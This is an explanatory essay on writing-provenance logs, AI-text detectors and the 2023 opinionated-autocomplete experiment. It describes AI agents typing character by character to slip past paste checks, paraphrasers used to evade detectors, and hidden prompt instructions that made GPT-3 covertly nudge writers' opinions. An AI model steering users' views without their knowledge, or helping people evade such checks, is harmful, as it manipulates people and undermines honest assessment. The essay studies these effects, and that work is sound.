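Any AI that the teacher allows is built into the same workspace. The student can ask it questions about the sources in a chat, or select a passage and choose "Fix grammar", "Improve writing", "Simplify" or "Make formal". Humanly checks each request against the policy before passing it to a model, and logs refusals as well as answers. The log distinguishes between text the AI inserted, chat replies the student copied, and grammar corrections. Boréal's announcement about the metadata made no such distinction. But an "Improve writing" request in Humanly's log could mean a moved comma or a new argument, so a reader would still have to look at what changed.

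If the teacher switches on *anomaly review*, Humanly flags five patterns for a person to check: text that accumulates very fast, text from an untracked source, frequent exits from the workspace, blocked attempts to copy or paste, and refused chat requests. A separate detector estimates whether a person or software is typing. Zhu and colleagues added it because AI agents can now type an essay into a browser one character at a time, which would evade a check for large pastes.

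They tested the detector on short discussion posts with a 20-minute limit. It caught 17 of 20 sessions run by an OpenAI agent and wrongly flagged none of the 17 usable human sessions. They also asked Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, to judge the same logs, and it caught 18 agent sessions and wrongly flagged one human session. With only 17 human sessions, the detector's true false-flag rate could be as high as about 20%. The detector only checks whether software is doing the typing, so a student who retypes an answer from ChatGPT by hand should pass.

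When the student submits the letter, Humanly closes the record and issues the *certificate*. This contains statistics on what she typed, what she pasted and what the AI supplied, along with the policy, the log and the results of any detectors. Humanly then adds a digital signature, a code it calculates from selected parts of the certificate using a secret key. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered a signed part.

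The seal protects the record after Humanly issues it, but the record is only as reliable as the platform that made it. Humanly is open source, so anyone can run a copy. A writer who did so would presumably also hold the secret key, and her seal would then be little better as evidence than her own word.

Finally, the teacher, the student herself or any reader with the link can act as a *verifier* and open the certificate. The verifier can read the log and *replay* the session, watching the letter grow and change. In a study with 30 people in each role, verifiers rated the fairness and trustworthiness of this evidence at 4.36 out of 5 on average. But they looked at fixed screenshots, and Zhu and colleagues measured how they felt about the evidence, so we don't know whether they would have caught a student who cheated.

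### Version histories and Grammarly Authorship

Most writers already have a weaker record. Google Docs automatically saves earlier versions of a document, and a browser extension called Draftback replays them like a video. The writing assistant Grammarly has a feature called Authorship, which tracks where text came from across several writing programs and produces a report the writer can share.

Zhu and colleagues compared these products with their own from the makers' public documentation:

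| What the product offers | Draftback | Grammarly Authorship | Humanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of text edits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of copying and pasting | Not documented | Yes | Yes |
| Log of AI assistance | Not documented | Yes | Yes |
| Log of leaving and returning to the workspace | Not documented | Not documented | Yes |
| Replay of the writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signature against later changes | Not documented | Not documented | Yes |

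Zhu and colleagues chose the features they compared, and their own product has all of them. The closest rival overall is Turnitin Clarity, in which teachers also set rules for AI use before students write. The row on AI assistance matters most for the two novels. A version history can show that a paragraph appeared between two saved versions, but Grammarly Authorship might have let an author show whether she typed it, pasted it or got it from an AI tool that Grammarly tracks.

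Some products include both a writing log and an AI detector but don't connect them. Zhu and colleagues tested one of these, GPTZero's browser extension, which also has an AI assistant. They had the assistant generate some text, and the detector rated it as human. The detector used only the finished wording, even though the same extension had generated the text. They describe this as an illustrative check, so it is little evidence of how often the detector is wrong.

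A version history has one practical advantage over Humanly, because a writer may already have one without having expected to need it. Writers can't use Humanly to record how they wrote a novel after they have written it.

### What a certificate proves

If the platform works properly and its operator is honest, a certificate proves that a given text was produced in a given session. It shows which passages the writer typed or pasted and which came from the built-in AI. That could clear a student whose teacher suspects her only because her prose is polished, provided the teacher accepts that she didn't copy the text from elsewhere.

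It can't rule out that she did. Zhu and colleagues state that a writer can retype AI text from elsewhere, dictate it, or bring it in through another device. Humanly records that she left the workspace but not which website or program she opened, and it records no departure if she reads from a phone beside the keyboard. Patterns of pauses and revisions can sometimes reveal copying, as in the experiment by Crossley and colleagues, but the copyists in that experiment were retyping essays word for word.

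A certificate also cannot show whose idea an argument was. If the letter writer had taken the traffic argument from a chat on her phone and reworded it, her certificate would still correctly record that she typed the whole letter.

A complete record of how Falade wrote his novel could have shown whether long passages were pasted in from elsewhere or typed and revised in the workspace. Evidence of typing and revision would have supported him much better than dated drafts. It wouldn't have confirmed that he used AI only for research, because a conversation with a chatbot in another window would appear only as an exit from the workspace, and a novelist has many innocent reasons to leave it.

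A novel is also much harder to record than a homework assignment. Zhu and colleagues designed Humanly for coursework, peer reviews and social media posts, and their typing test asked for at most 2,000 characters. A novelist works for months or years, often on more than one device. If she writes a chapter in another program and pastes it in, Humanly may mark it as text from an untracked source, even though she wrote every word.

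### Surveillance, privacy and the burden of proof

Logging a writer's typing, pauses and absences from the screen is surveillance, even if it is meant to protect her. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that recording could become routine and that institutions could use certificates as a shortcut to punishment. They propose telling writers in advance what the platform records and treating the certificate as an aid to human judgment. This works well for a novelist who records herself and can stop whenever she likes, but a student whose grade depends on the session can't refuse so easily. In the user study, writers rated their side of the process 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.36 from verifiers, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording.

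A replay can also expose things the writer chose not to publish. If the letter writer had typed her neighbour's name and the reason for her clinic visits, then deleted both, anyone who watched the full replay could see them. Zhu and colleagues want writers to know whether a public link shows the whole replay or only a summary, and how long the platform keeps the data. A summary protects the neighbour's privacy, but it leaves out the false starts and revisions that make a replay persuasive. One compromise is to let a single trusted person watch the replay and give everyone else the totals.

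Other writers can't produce a useful log even if they are willing. Someone who writes longhand and then types it up will leave a log much like a copyist's, with few pauses or changes. Someone who dictates because typing is painful may leave almost no typing at all. These writers can keep their notebooks and recordings, and a reasonable judge would give these some weight, but Mertens's notebook did not settle her agent's doubts.

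The most serious complaint about certificates is that they encourage people to expect accused authors to prove their innocence. SmarterArticles objects that Falade lost his deal without a hearing, a standard of proof, an appeal or any finding of fact. Plagiarism Today agrees that authors are now in effect guilty until proven innocent, but advises them to write in software that keeps a history, save their notes, disclose any use of AI and back everything up. Illingworth also recommends keeping an audit trail and argues that it protects people who use AI honestly as well.

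Agents and publishers aren't courts, and no one has a right to a $2 million contract. They may reasonably refuse to vouch for a book they have come to doubt, particularly when a publisher's copyright could depend on how the author wrote it. But the public can easily mistake a decision to avoid a financial risk for a finding that the author lied.

Advising writers to keep logs can help those who do but make things worse for those who don't. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an editor thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain novelist had a model write her chapters, and the novelist has no log. If only 5% of honest novelists keep a full log and dishonest ones never have a convincing one (though in practice some would forge one), the missing log should raise the editor's estimate only to about 10.5%. If 90% of honest novelists kept logs, it would raise the estimate to about 53%. A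 novelist who writes on paper would have done nothing differently, but the editor would now have reason to think she was more likely guilty than not.

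## Estimating AI involvement from the finished text

When nobody has kept a log of the writing, as with the two disputed novels, people have to rely on the finished text. Stylometry is the oldest systematic way to study it. Long before language models, scholars compared habits such as how often a writer uses "of" or "and" to decide which of several people had written an anonymous text. Many AI-text detectors use the same idea to decide whether a person or a machine wrote something.

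Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used 14 measurements of style, and the two that mattered most are easy to work out. *Lexical diversity* is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The bus is free and the clinic is near" has nine words, seven of them different, so its lexical diversity is 7/9, or 0.78. *Entropy* measures how evenly a text spreads its words:

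*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ *p*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the share of the text's words that are *w*. The sentence about the bus has an entropy of 2.73 bits. It would have 3.17 if all nine words were different and 0 if they were all the same.

Across about 45,000 texts, from Wikipedia articles to Reddit stories, the average lexical diversity of AI text was two standard deviations above the human average, and its average entropy was one standard deviation above. A simple formula that weighted the 14 measurements distinguished AI text from human text with 92% accuracy. When the AI texts came only from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B or GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy was about 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

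Shan and colleagues then had three models edit human texts and found that editing differs from generation in kind, not just in degree. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy, whereas AI-generated text has higher entropy. (They also report that editing sharply lowers the overall proportion of content words, but this is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by type of edit, which shows the proportion rising for seven of eight types.) A detector trained on purely AI-generated text may therefore rely on the wrong features when a person wrote the text and a model revised it.

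People often ask AI to edit their own writing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of over a million ChatGPT conversations in which roughly two-thirds of writing-related messages asked the model to modify the user's text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, a detector can at least look for the boundary. But if the model paraphrases the person's paragraph, every sentence expresses the person's idea in the model's wording, and neither "human" nor "AI" is the right label for any of them. For paraphrased text like this, *EditLens* therefore estimates how much the AI changed instead of assigning authorship.

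### EditLens: one score for the whole text

EditLens comes from Pangram Labs, which makes AI detectors, and two American universities. Thai and colleagues began with reviews, stories, news and educational web pages that people had written before language models came into wide use in 2022. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts, using a list of 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". The models also wrote a new text to match each human one. The training set had 60,000 examples and the test set 6,000.

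The training labels come from comparing each edited text with its source. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The *cosine distance* between two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Thai and colleagues treated a distance of up to 0.03 as human writing, since it might reflect only a corrected typo, and a distance of 0.15 or more as fully AI-generated. In between, the amount of editing is

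(distance − 0.03) / 0.12,

so a distance of 0.09 counts as half. The upper cut-off has an awkward consequence. A writer whose long draft a model reworked thoroughly can get the same label as someone who typed a one-line request.

To check these labels, Thai and colleagues asked three people with long experience of AI text to look at 100 human texts, each with two edited versions, and choose the version with more AI editing. Excluding cases people called a tie, agreement among the three people and the distance measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

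The best version of EditLens is a retrained copy of Mistral Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters. It takes only the edited text as input, without the source. It estimates the probability that the text falls into each of four bands, from almost no editing to almost complete rewriting. Its score is the average of the bands' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities.

EditLens correctly classified 90% of the test texts as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated, compared with 75% for the commercial detector GPTZero. It was weakest on AI-edited texts, with an F1 of 0.87. Its average F1 over the three classes was 0.90, but this fell to 0.87 on emails, which were missing from its training data, and to 0.85 on texts from a language model that was also missing from its training data.

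The score also seems to respond specifically to AI editing. One round of AI editing raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average but left the score of an AI text almost unchanged. When human experts edited AI text, the score fell in 89% of cases.

Accuracy and F1 mix missed edits with false accusations, which have very different costs. Shan and colleagues separated them, using two smaller public versions of EditLens. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a chosen share of human texts (its false-positive rate) and then counted how many AI-edited texts it caught:

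| Human texts wrongly flagged | Caught by the 14 style measurements | Caught by EditLens (RoBERTa) | Caught by EditLens (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5% | 60.6% | 76.0% |
| 5% | 33.8% | 79.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 47.0% | 87.9% | 93.3% |

EditLens is much better than the style measurements at this task. It takes the words themselves as input, including words that are common in AI edits, such as "notably", which appeared 27 times as often in the edited texts as in the human ones.

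The exact percentages are less certain. All the edited texts in this test came from just 20 human originals, and the editing instructions came from EditLens's own test list. Shan and colleagues also set the thresholds using the same texts they tested on. A school that adopted one of these thresholds could get a different false-positive rate on its own students' writing.

A separate analysis looked at a different mistake, labeling edited texts as fully AI-generated, using 273,420 edited versions of 980 originals. The Llama version of EditLens classified 68% of the edited texts as edited, 5% as human and 27% as fully AI-generated. It classified only 1% as fully AI-generated after requests to fix grammar, but 38% after requests for clarity, such as "Make the main idea clearer". The rate was also higher for texts edited by Llama (40%) than for those edited by GPT-oss (12%). Two students with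 equally good drafts could make the same permitted request and get different verdicts because they used different assistants.

### MixDetect: which words, and how much

A single score can't tell a teacher whether a model touched up every sentence or replaced one paragraph. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, built a system that makes two estimates for each word: whether an AI edited it and, if so, how heavily. For a whole text they define

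*S* = *QM*,

where *Q*, the scope, is the proportion of words affected and *M*, the intensity, is the average size of the change to those words. If a model lightly changes 80 words out of 100, with an intensity of 0.25 each, *S* is 0.2. If it inserts 20 entirely new words into a text that then has 100, *S* is also 0.2.

The labels again come from pairs of source and edited texts, mostly EditLens's own. A program first finds runs of words that are identical in both versions and marks them as kept. In the gaps, it pairs up old and new words that have similar meanings in context, without letting the pairs cross. Each word in the edited text then gets a label:

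| What happened to the word | Edited? | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the source | No | None |
| Replaced a source word | Yes | 1 minus the similarity of the two words in context |
| Inserted with no counterpart | Yes | 1 |

Bao and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a much smaller model than Mistral Small, to predict these labels from the edited text alone. They trained one version only on human and AI-edited texts, and another also on fully AI-generated texts, in which every word counts as an insertion.

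If we pick one edited and one unedited word at random from the test texts, MixDetect gives the edited word a higher score 88.5% of the time. The two words can come from different texts, so some of this success may come from recognising heavily edited texts, which is easier than finding the edits inside a text. MixDetect is worse at estimating intensity, or how much a model did, than at finding where a model made edits. For words that replaced other words, the correlation between estimated and labelled intensity was only 0.38.

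On the three-way task, the version trained on all three kinds of text had an average F1 of 0.916, compared with 0.881 for EditLens. But Bao and colleagues used the small RoBERTa version of EditLens, and the 24-billion-parameter version scored 0.904 in Thai and colleagues' own test. The real improvement may be slight, although reaching this level with such a small model is still useful.

Bao and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, so a teacher can't tell how many human essays would exceed a given threshold. They did test MixDetect on 86 essays that people had revised by hand. The first drafts and the human revisions both had an average *S* of 0.011, whereas AI revisions of the same essays averaged 0.594. In all 86 cases, the AI revision scored higher than both human versions. This is good evidence that MixDetect doesn't mistake ordinary revision for AI editing, at least in essays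 of this kind.

### What counts as the AI's share

Both systems learn from labels that someone had to define, and the definition decides a good deal of the answer. Suppose the letter writer had kept her own reason for free buses:

"My neighbour skips clinic appointments because she cannot pay the fare."

One assistant paraphrases this as "Unable to afford the fare, my neighbour misses medical appointments." Another changes one word: "My neighbour skips clinic appointments because she won't pay the fare."

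| Measure | Paraphrase | One-word change |
|---|---|---|
| New words in the edited sentence | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Edit distance in words, divided by the longer length | 11 of 11 (100%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Change in meaning | Almost none | The neighbour goes from poor to stubborn |

The edit distance for the paraphrase reaches 100% because the assistant moved a clause to the front. This shifted the shared words so far that keeping them would not reduce the number of edits, so the shortest way to turn one sentence into the other is to replace ten words and delete the eleventh. Yet half the words in the paraphrase are hers, and so is all of its information. The three measures disagree about which assistant did more, but none of them is simply wrong. A teacher marking prose style has reason to count words, while the neighbour would mind the second edit far more.

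Deletions are a further problem because some labels miss them. Thai and colleagues also trained a version of EditLens on a different label, the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close counterpart in the source. They point out that deleting text alone doesn't change this measure. MixDetect's labels also ignore deleted words, since these have no position in the new text. If an assistant cut the neighbour out of the letter and changed nothing else, both sets of labels would show no editing.

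The two teams even disagree about how a good detector should respond when an AI edits AI-written text. EditLens's score barely changes, which Thai and colleagues regard as a sign that it works. MixDetect's score rises, by between 0.06 and 0.16 in the version trained without fully AI-generated texts, and Bao and colleagues regard this rise as a sign that their detector works. *Your AI Text is not Mine* (2026) argues more broadly that datasets in this field often set their own criteria, sometimes without stating them, and that these criteria have little to do with what people need in practice.

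One way around the choice of measure is to define the labels by what the model was asked to do. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use four classes:

| Class | How they produced the text |
|---|---|
| Human | A person wrote it without AI |
| Low AI involvement | The model rewrote a human text sentence by sentence, keeping the facts and the order |
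| High AI involvement | The model saw the whole human text and could restructure it |
| Fully AI | The model saw only a short opening and wrote the rest |

These boundaries match distinctions a school might want to enforce, but they don't correspond to a fixed amount of change. For rewrites by GPT-4o, the edit distance that best separated low from high involvement was 0.23 in news articles and 0.61 in five-sentence stories. A rewrite with a distance of 0.4 would look like high involvement in an article and low involvement in a story. The labels are also based on what the researchers requested, even if the model didn't follow the instructions.

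Zhao and colleagues trained a detector that correctly classified 98% of news texts when GPT-4o had done the writing, but only 73% of introductions to scientific papers. They then ran the AI-involved texts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing program. Accuracy on news fell to 77% after one pass and 67% after two. Adding paraphrased texts to the training data raised these figures to 95% and 93%.

They gave each paraphrased text the same label as before, reasoning that paraphrasing changes a text's surface and not the process that first produced it. This makes sense if the aim is to catch people hiding their use of AI. But DIPPER is a language model, so a student who used it on her essay would have had more help from AI than before, and a measure of editing should detect that. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modelling the creator and the editor of a text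 separately. It looks for the creator in how the argument fits together and for the editor in the style of its smallest units.

### Nine versions of one document

Most of these tests use texts that a model edited once. Real drafts often go back and forth, with a model polishing some sentences on Monday and shortening others on Tuesday. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, built a dataset called OpAI-Bench to study what happens along the way. It starts from 15,722 human essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. A model edits a growing share of the sentences in each, and every version builds on the one before:

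| Version | Operation | Sentences edited so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% |
| 1 | Polish | 15% |
| 2 | Paraphrase | 25% |
| 3 | Change the style | 40% |
| 4 | Compress | 50% |
| 5 | Expand | 60% |
| 6 | Change the style | 75% |
| 7 | Paraphrase | 90% |
| 8 | Polish | 100% |

Once the model has edited a sentence, every word in that sentence counts as AI-written from then on, even if the model changed only one.

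More AI editing did not reliably make detection easier. When Bsharat and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the edited sentences in student essays, its F1 rose from 0.22 in version 1 to 0.66 in version 3, fell to 0.53 in version 4 and reached 0.82 in version 6. Several other detectors also did worse around version 4. The researchers conclude that mixed versions are often harder to detect than either the human original or the heavily edited text.

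Version 4 is halfway between human and AI, but it is also the only version in which the model compresses sentences. Bsharat and colleagues therefore ran further tests that varied one factor at a time. With the share of edited sentences held constant, compression was generally harder to detect than paraphrase or expansion. When they made every version directly from the human original, the drop at version 4 shrank but did not disappear. So the middle versions are hard to detect partly because they mix human and AI text, partly because of the kind of editing, and partly because of repeated revision. A real document might show no such drop if the model expanded sentences at the halfway stage instead of compressing them.

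The human originals also show how often existing detectors mistake human writing for AI writing. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used method that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, flagged 48% of the human news articles and 49% of version 1. Bsharat and colleagues describe this as detecting early edits, but the two rates are almost the same, so the detector was not distinguishing edited articles from unedited ones. By version 8, when a model had edited every sentence, the detector flagged only 24%, which is half the rate for the human originals.

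RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing program, had almost no false flags on news, but it caught only 2% of the fully edited articles. It wrongly flagged 29% of student essays. This study did not test EditLens or MixDetect, which would probably do better. The results show why a single advertised error rate means little without the kind of text it applies to, and why detectors could contradict one another over Orélien's novel.

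### Error rates across a large collection

An error rate that is too high for judging one student may be acceptable for studying a million web pages, because a researcher can correct the total without knowing which pages the detector got wrong. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, and it flags a share *r* of all pages, the true share of AI pages is

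(*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

According to the marketing site Relevant Audience, the American polling and research organisation Pew Research Center published an analysis in August 2026 of almost half a million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Using an open detection model, Pew found signs of AI writing or editing on about 10% of the English-language pages it sampled in July, and on more than a third of pages dated after the release of ChatGPT.

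Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human pages (both rates are invented). If it flags 10% of all pages, the true AI share is 10.1%, and about nine in ten flags are right. If it instead wrongly flags 5% of human pages, the true share is only 5.9%, and nearly half the flags are wrong. The correction therefore depends on knowing the false-positive rate for web pages, which can differ from the rate for essays or news. Pew warns that its result describes large collections and can't be used to label any single document.

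Other estimates are higher. The marketing company Graphite estimated that 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated, and a preprint found AI assistance on 35% of new websites by mid-2025. These figures measure different things from Pew's, so they don't necessarily conflict with it. But according to Relevant Audience, all three relied on the same family of detectors, so they could share the same errors.

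### Matching a text to a writer's earlier work

An investigator can compare a text with the supposed author's other writing instead of with AI writing in general. This is closer to the original purpose of stylometry. A standard method, Burrows's Delta, takes the most common words in a set of texts and measures how far each text's rate for each word is from the average, in standard deviations. The Delta between two texts is the average gap between these figures. Common words such as "the" and "but" are useful because writers use them on any topic and seldom think about them.

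AI revision changes these habits. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories. Each model rewrote every story three times, once when asked to improve it, once when asked simply to rewrite it, and once when asked to improve it while keeping the author's voice. Van Nuenen compared the resulting 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

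All three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction. Common grammatical words, contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, while words became longer and more varied and punctuation more elaborate. The request to keep the author's voice reduced these changes by about a third but did not reverse them. It worked better at stopping the models from adding dramatic or literary phrases than from removing contractions and "I".

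Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its own source by style. This worked for 14.3% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4 and hardly more often than chance for those by Claude and Gemini. Stylometry deliberately leaves out most of the content, which would have made many of the matches easy because the rewrites told nearly the same stories. If style no longer links a rewritten story to its own original, it is even less likely to link it to something else the author wrote years earlier.

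A mismatch with earlier work is therefore ambiguous. If the letter about free buses looked nothing like the writer's previous letters, she might have had a model write it, or she might have written every sentence herself and then asked the model to improve them. A human copy-editor or a change of genre could also explain some of the difference. Falade and Orélien were each publishing a first novel, so an investigator would have to compare each novel with its author's messages, essays or other writing, which would differ from a novel even if no model had been involved in either.

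## The 2023 experiment with opinionated autocomplete

Finding out whether a model changed a writer's mind requires a comparison with people who answered the same question without the model, which even a perfect detector can't provide. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison with 1,506 participants. Earlier experiments had indicated that biased suggestions could change what people write in restaurant and film reviews. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes the 2023 experiment as the first to show that writing with an AI tool can also sway what a person thinks.

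About two-thirds of the participants wrote with an *opinionated assistant*, in this case one designed to favour one side of an issue. The term covers any writing assistant whose suggestions favour one side, whether by design or by accident.

### The task and the hidden instructions

Jakesch and colleagues paid American adults $1.50 for about six minutes' work on a page that imitated a Reddit discussion. Each participant had to write at least five sentences in reply to a question about whether social media is good for society. The researchers chose this question because it matters politically but isn't so divisive that entrenched views would hinder discussion. They randomly assigned 507 people to write without an assistant, 508 to write with one that produced text arguing social media is good, and 491 with one that produced text arguing it is bad.

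The editor in this experiment offered suggestions automatically, whereas writers in CoAuthor had to request them. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, the editor requested a continuation from GPT-3, and grey text began to appear about a second and a half after the pause. The suggestion was at least two sentences long and appeared letter by letter, at an uneven pace meant to resemble a co-writer typing. Each press of the tab key accepted one word, so accepting a whole sentence took several presses. Participants could also request a different suggestion or keep typing.

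The researchers steered GPT-3 toward an opinion without retraining it. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so they put an instruction before the participant's text. This worked, but when a participant argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to continue her argument. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before her last sentence, close to where GPT-3 would start writing.

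Suppose a participant with the favourable assistant has typed "I deleted my accounts last year. I sleep better now." GPT-3 would receive this, with the hidden instructions in italics:

> *Is social media good for society? Explain why social media is good for society:* I deleted my accounts last year. *One sentence continuing the essay explaining why social media is good:* I sleep better now.

The participant would see only her own two sentences and what GPT-3 added. The researchers also tried fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), but the fine-tuned models didn't reliably take the intended side. Two lines of plain English worked more reliably, and anyone who runs a writing assistant could add them.

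In a sample of GPT-3's suggestions, 86% of the complete sentences took the intended side and 8% were balanced. When GPT-3 finished a sentence the participant had begun, only 62% took the intended side, evidently because the participant's opening words also influenced the suggestion.

### Measuring what people said and what they thought

To measure the opinions expressed in the posts, Jakesch and colleagues split them into 9,223 sentences and recruited 500 other people to judge them. Each judge read 25 sentences and marked whether each one argued that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. When two judges marked the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time, which gives an agreement score of 0.76 after correcting for chance.

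After the writing task, the researchers surveyed participants about their views. The main question was whether, overall, they would say social media is good for society. Other questions covered friendships, mental health, false information and government regulation. The editor also logged keystrokes and every suggestion.

The researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel bound to stick to it. With about 500 people randomly assigned to each group, the lack of earlier opinions matters little for estimating the average effect, but it makes it harder to tell which people changed their minds.

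### The shift in the posts

The charts in the published version of the paper give these percentages:

| Group | Sentences arguing "bad" | Sentences arguing "good" | Survey answer "no" | Survey answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical assistant | 53% | 18% | 41% | 26% |
| No assistant | 36% | 28% | 33% | 35% |
| Favourable assistant | 25% | 45% | 25% | 45% |

Jakesch and colleagues write that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good, and that people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures are odds ratios, which come out larger than a simple comparison of percentages. The odds of a sentence arguing "good" are the share that do divided by the share that don't, so the odds ratio for the favourable assistant is

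(0.45 / 0.55) / (0.28 / 0.72) = 2.1,

which matches the reported 2.04 apart from rounding. The share itself rose from 28% to 45%, or 1.6 times. For the critical assistant the odds doubled, while the share of "bad" sentences rose about 1.5 times. (The paper's text puts the control group's share of "bad" sentences at 38%, but its four percentages for that group then add up to 105%. The 36% in the chart also reproduces the odds ratio of 2.0, so it is probably the right figure.)

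The researchers also gave each post an average score, counting a "good" sentence as 1, a "bad" one as −1 and the rest as 0. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 towards its own side. Dividing that by the standard deviation of 0.58 gives an *effect size d* of 0.5. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, although the researchers call this effect large.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the model's suggestions, wrote about 25% jointly with the model, and accepted 11.5% whole. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, and one in ten had the model write more than three-quarters of their post.

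Those modest shares are nevertheless enough to account for most of the shift in the posts. Assume that the accepted text was as slanted as the sample of suggestions, and that the sentences people typed unaided split in the same way as the control group's. With the favourable assistant, the expected share of "good" sentences is then

0.115 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.62 + 0.63 × 0.28 = 0.43,

compared with the 45% that the judges found. The same sum for the critical assistant gives 48% "bad" sentences, compared with 53%. This is only a rough check, since people may have picked the less slanted suggestions. But it means that the posts could have changed a good deal even if hardly anyone had typed a different argument, let alone come to believe one.

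The posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and by a similar amount throughout. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistant didn't influence writers mainly through convincing arguments, whose effect they would expect to build up gradually. But accepted suggestions would produce the same flat pattern, because a slanted first sentence adds as much to the score as a slanted fifth one.

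### The shift in the survey

The survey contained no suggestions to accept, so it is better evidence that opinions changed. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

For a ten-point rise, at least ten in every hundred people would have to change their answer, for example eight from "no" to "yes" and two from "neutral" to "yes". The number could be much higher if some people reacted against the assistant and moved away from its side.

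Measured by *d*, the effect on opinions looks less than half as large as the effect on the posts, but part of that gap comes from how *d* is calculated. One answer to a three-way question varies more from person to person than an average over five or more sentences, and *d* shrinks as that variation grows. If we score the survey answers as −1, 0 and 1 as well, the favourable assistant moved the average by about 0.18, against 0.29 in the posts. This comparison is loose too, because the two scales measure different things, but it suggests that the assistant influenced people to write things they weren't quite willing to repeat as their own opinion a few minutes later.

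Comparing people who had an assistant with a control group that had none doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant's opinions, because using an assistant could itself have affected people's answers. But the two assistants looked and behaved alike, and they moved people in opposite directions. The share answering "yes" was 45% in one assisted group and 26% in the other, and the obvious explanation for this 19-point difference is the side the suggestions favored.

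### Whether people just wanted to finish

Paid participants have a reason to accept whatever text gets them to five sentences soonest. If they did, the slant in their posts would reflect convenience, and it would say little about how people write when they care about the result. Jakesch and colleagues tested this by grouping posts by how long they took to write:

| Time spent on the post | Average shift towards the assistant's side |
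|---|---|
| Under 160 seconds | 0.38 |
| Four to six minutes | 0.20 |
| All posts | 0.29 |

The quickest writers shifted almost twice as far as those who took four to six minutes, so convenience probably played a part. The slower writers had ample time for five sentences, and their posts still shifted by 0.20 (*d* = 0.34). The researchers conclude that convenience can't explain the whole effect.

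That conclusion is reasonable, but writing time is an awkward way to sort people because the assistant affects it. Someone who would have needed four minutes on her own might accept three suggested sentences and finish in two and a half. She then counts as a quick writer because she accepted so much, even if she read every word carefully, while people who ignored the suggestions stay in the slower group. Sorting this way would produce a larger shift among quick writers even if nobody had been careless, and it gives up some of the protection of random assignment.

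The assistant saved writers little time. In 1,291 of these sessions that Bhat and colleagues later reanalysed, writers with an assistant took about 250 seconds on average and those without one took 269, although about 31% of the first group's text came from accepted suggestions. Reading the suggestions evidently used up much of the time that accepting them saved. Participants may still have found judging a sentence less tiring than composing one.

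Convenience is a much weaker explanation for the shift in survey answers, because someone who accepted a sentence just to finish the task gains nothing by answering differently afterwards. But accepting text for convenience could still have changed her answers indirectly. She might want to be consistent with the post she had just submitted, or she might infer her opinion from it. The paper discusses the second possibility among several psychological explanations. The comparison by writing time can't exclude either one.

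### Whether people guessed the purpose

Participants in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Jakesch and colleagues tried to reduce it by not asking the main survey question right after the writing task. They also asked participants what the study was about. Most said people's views on social media or how people use writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

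That 14% would fall slightly short of producing the result by themselves, even if every one of them who had used the favourable assistant answered "yes" to please the researchers. Since 35% of people said "yes" without an assistant, about a third of the 14% would have said it anyway. That leaves about 9 people in every hundred who could have switched, and the actual rise was 10.

Some people may have had suspicions they didn't write down, and others may have guessed the purpose and resisted. A demand effect could therefore have added to the shift or hidden some of it, but it is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

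### Who noticed the slant

After the survey, the people who had used an assistant rated it. The researchers divided them by whether the model had argued for or against the opinion they remembered holding before the task:

| The writer's earlier opinion, as she recalled it | Sentences written without suggestions | Agreed the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" | Agreed the assistant "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument |
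|---|---|---|---|
| Same side as the model | 59% | 80% | 34% |
| Neutral | 62% | 64% | 23% |
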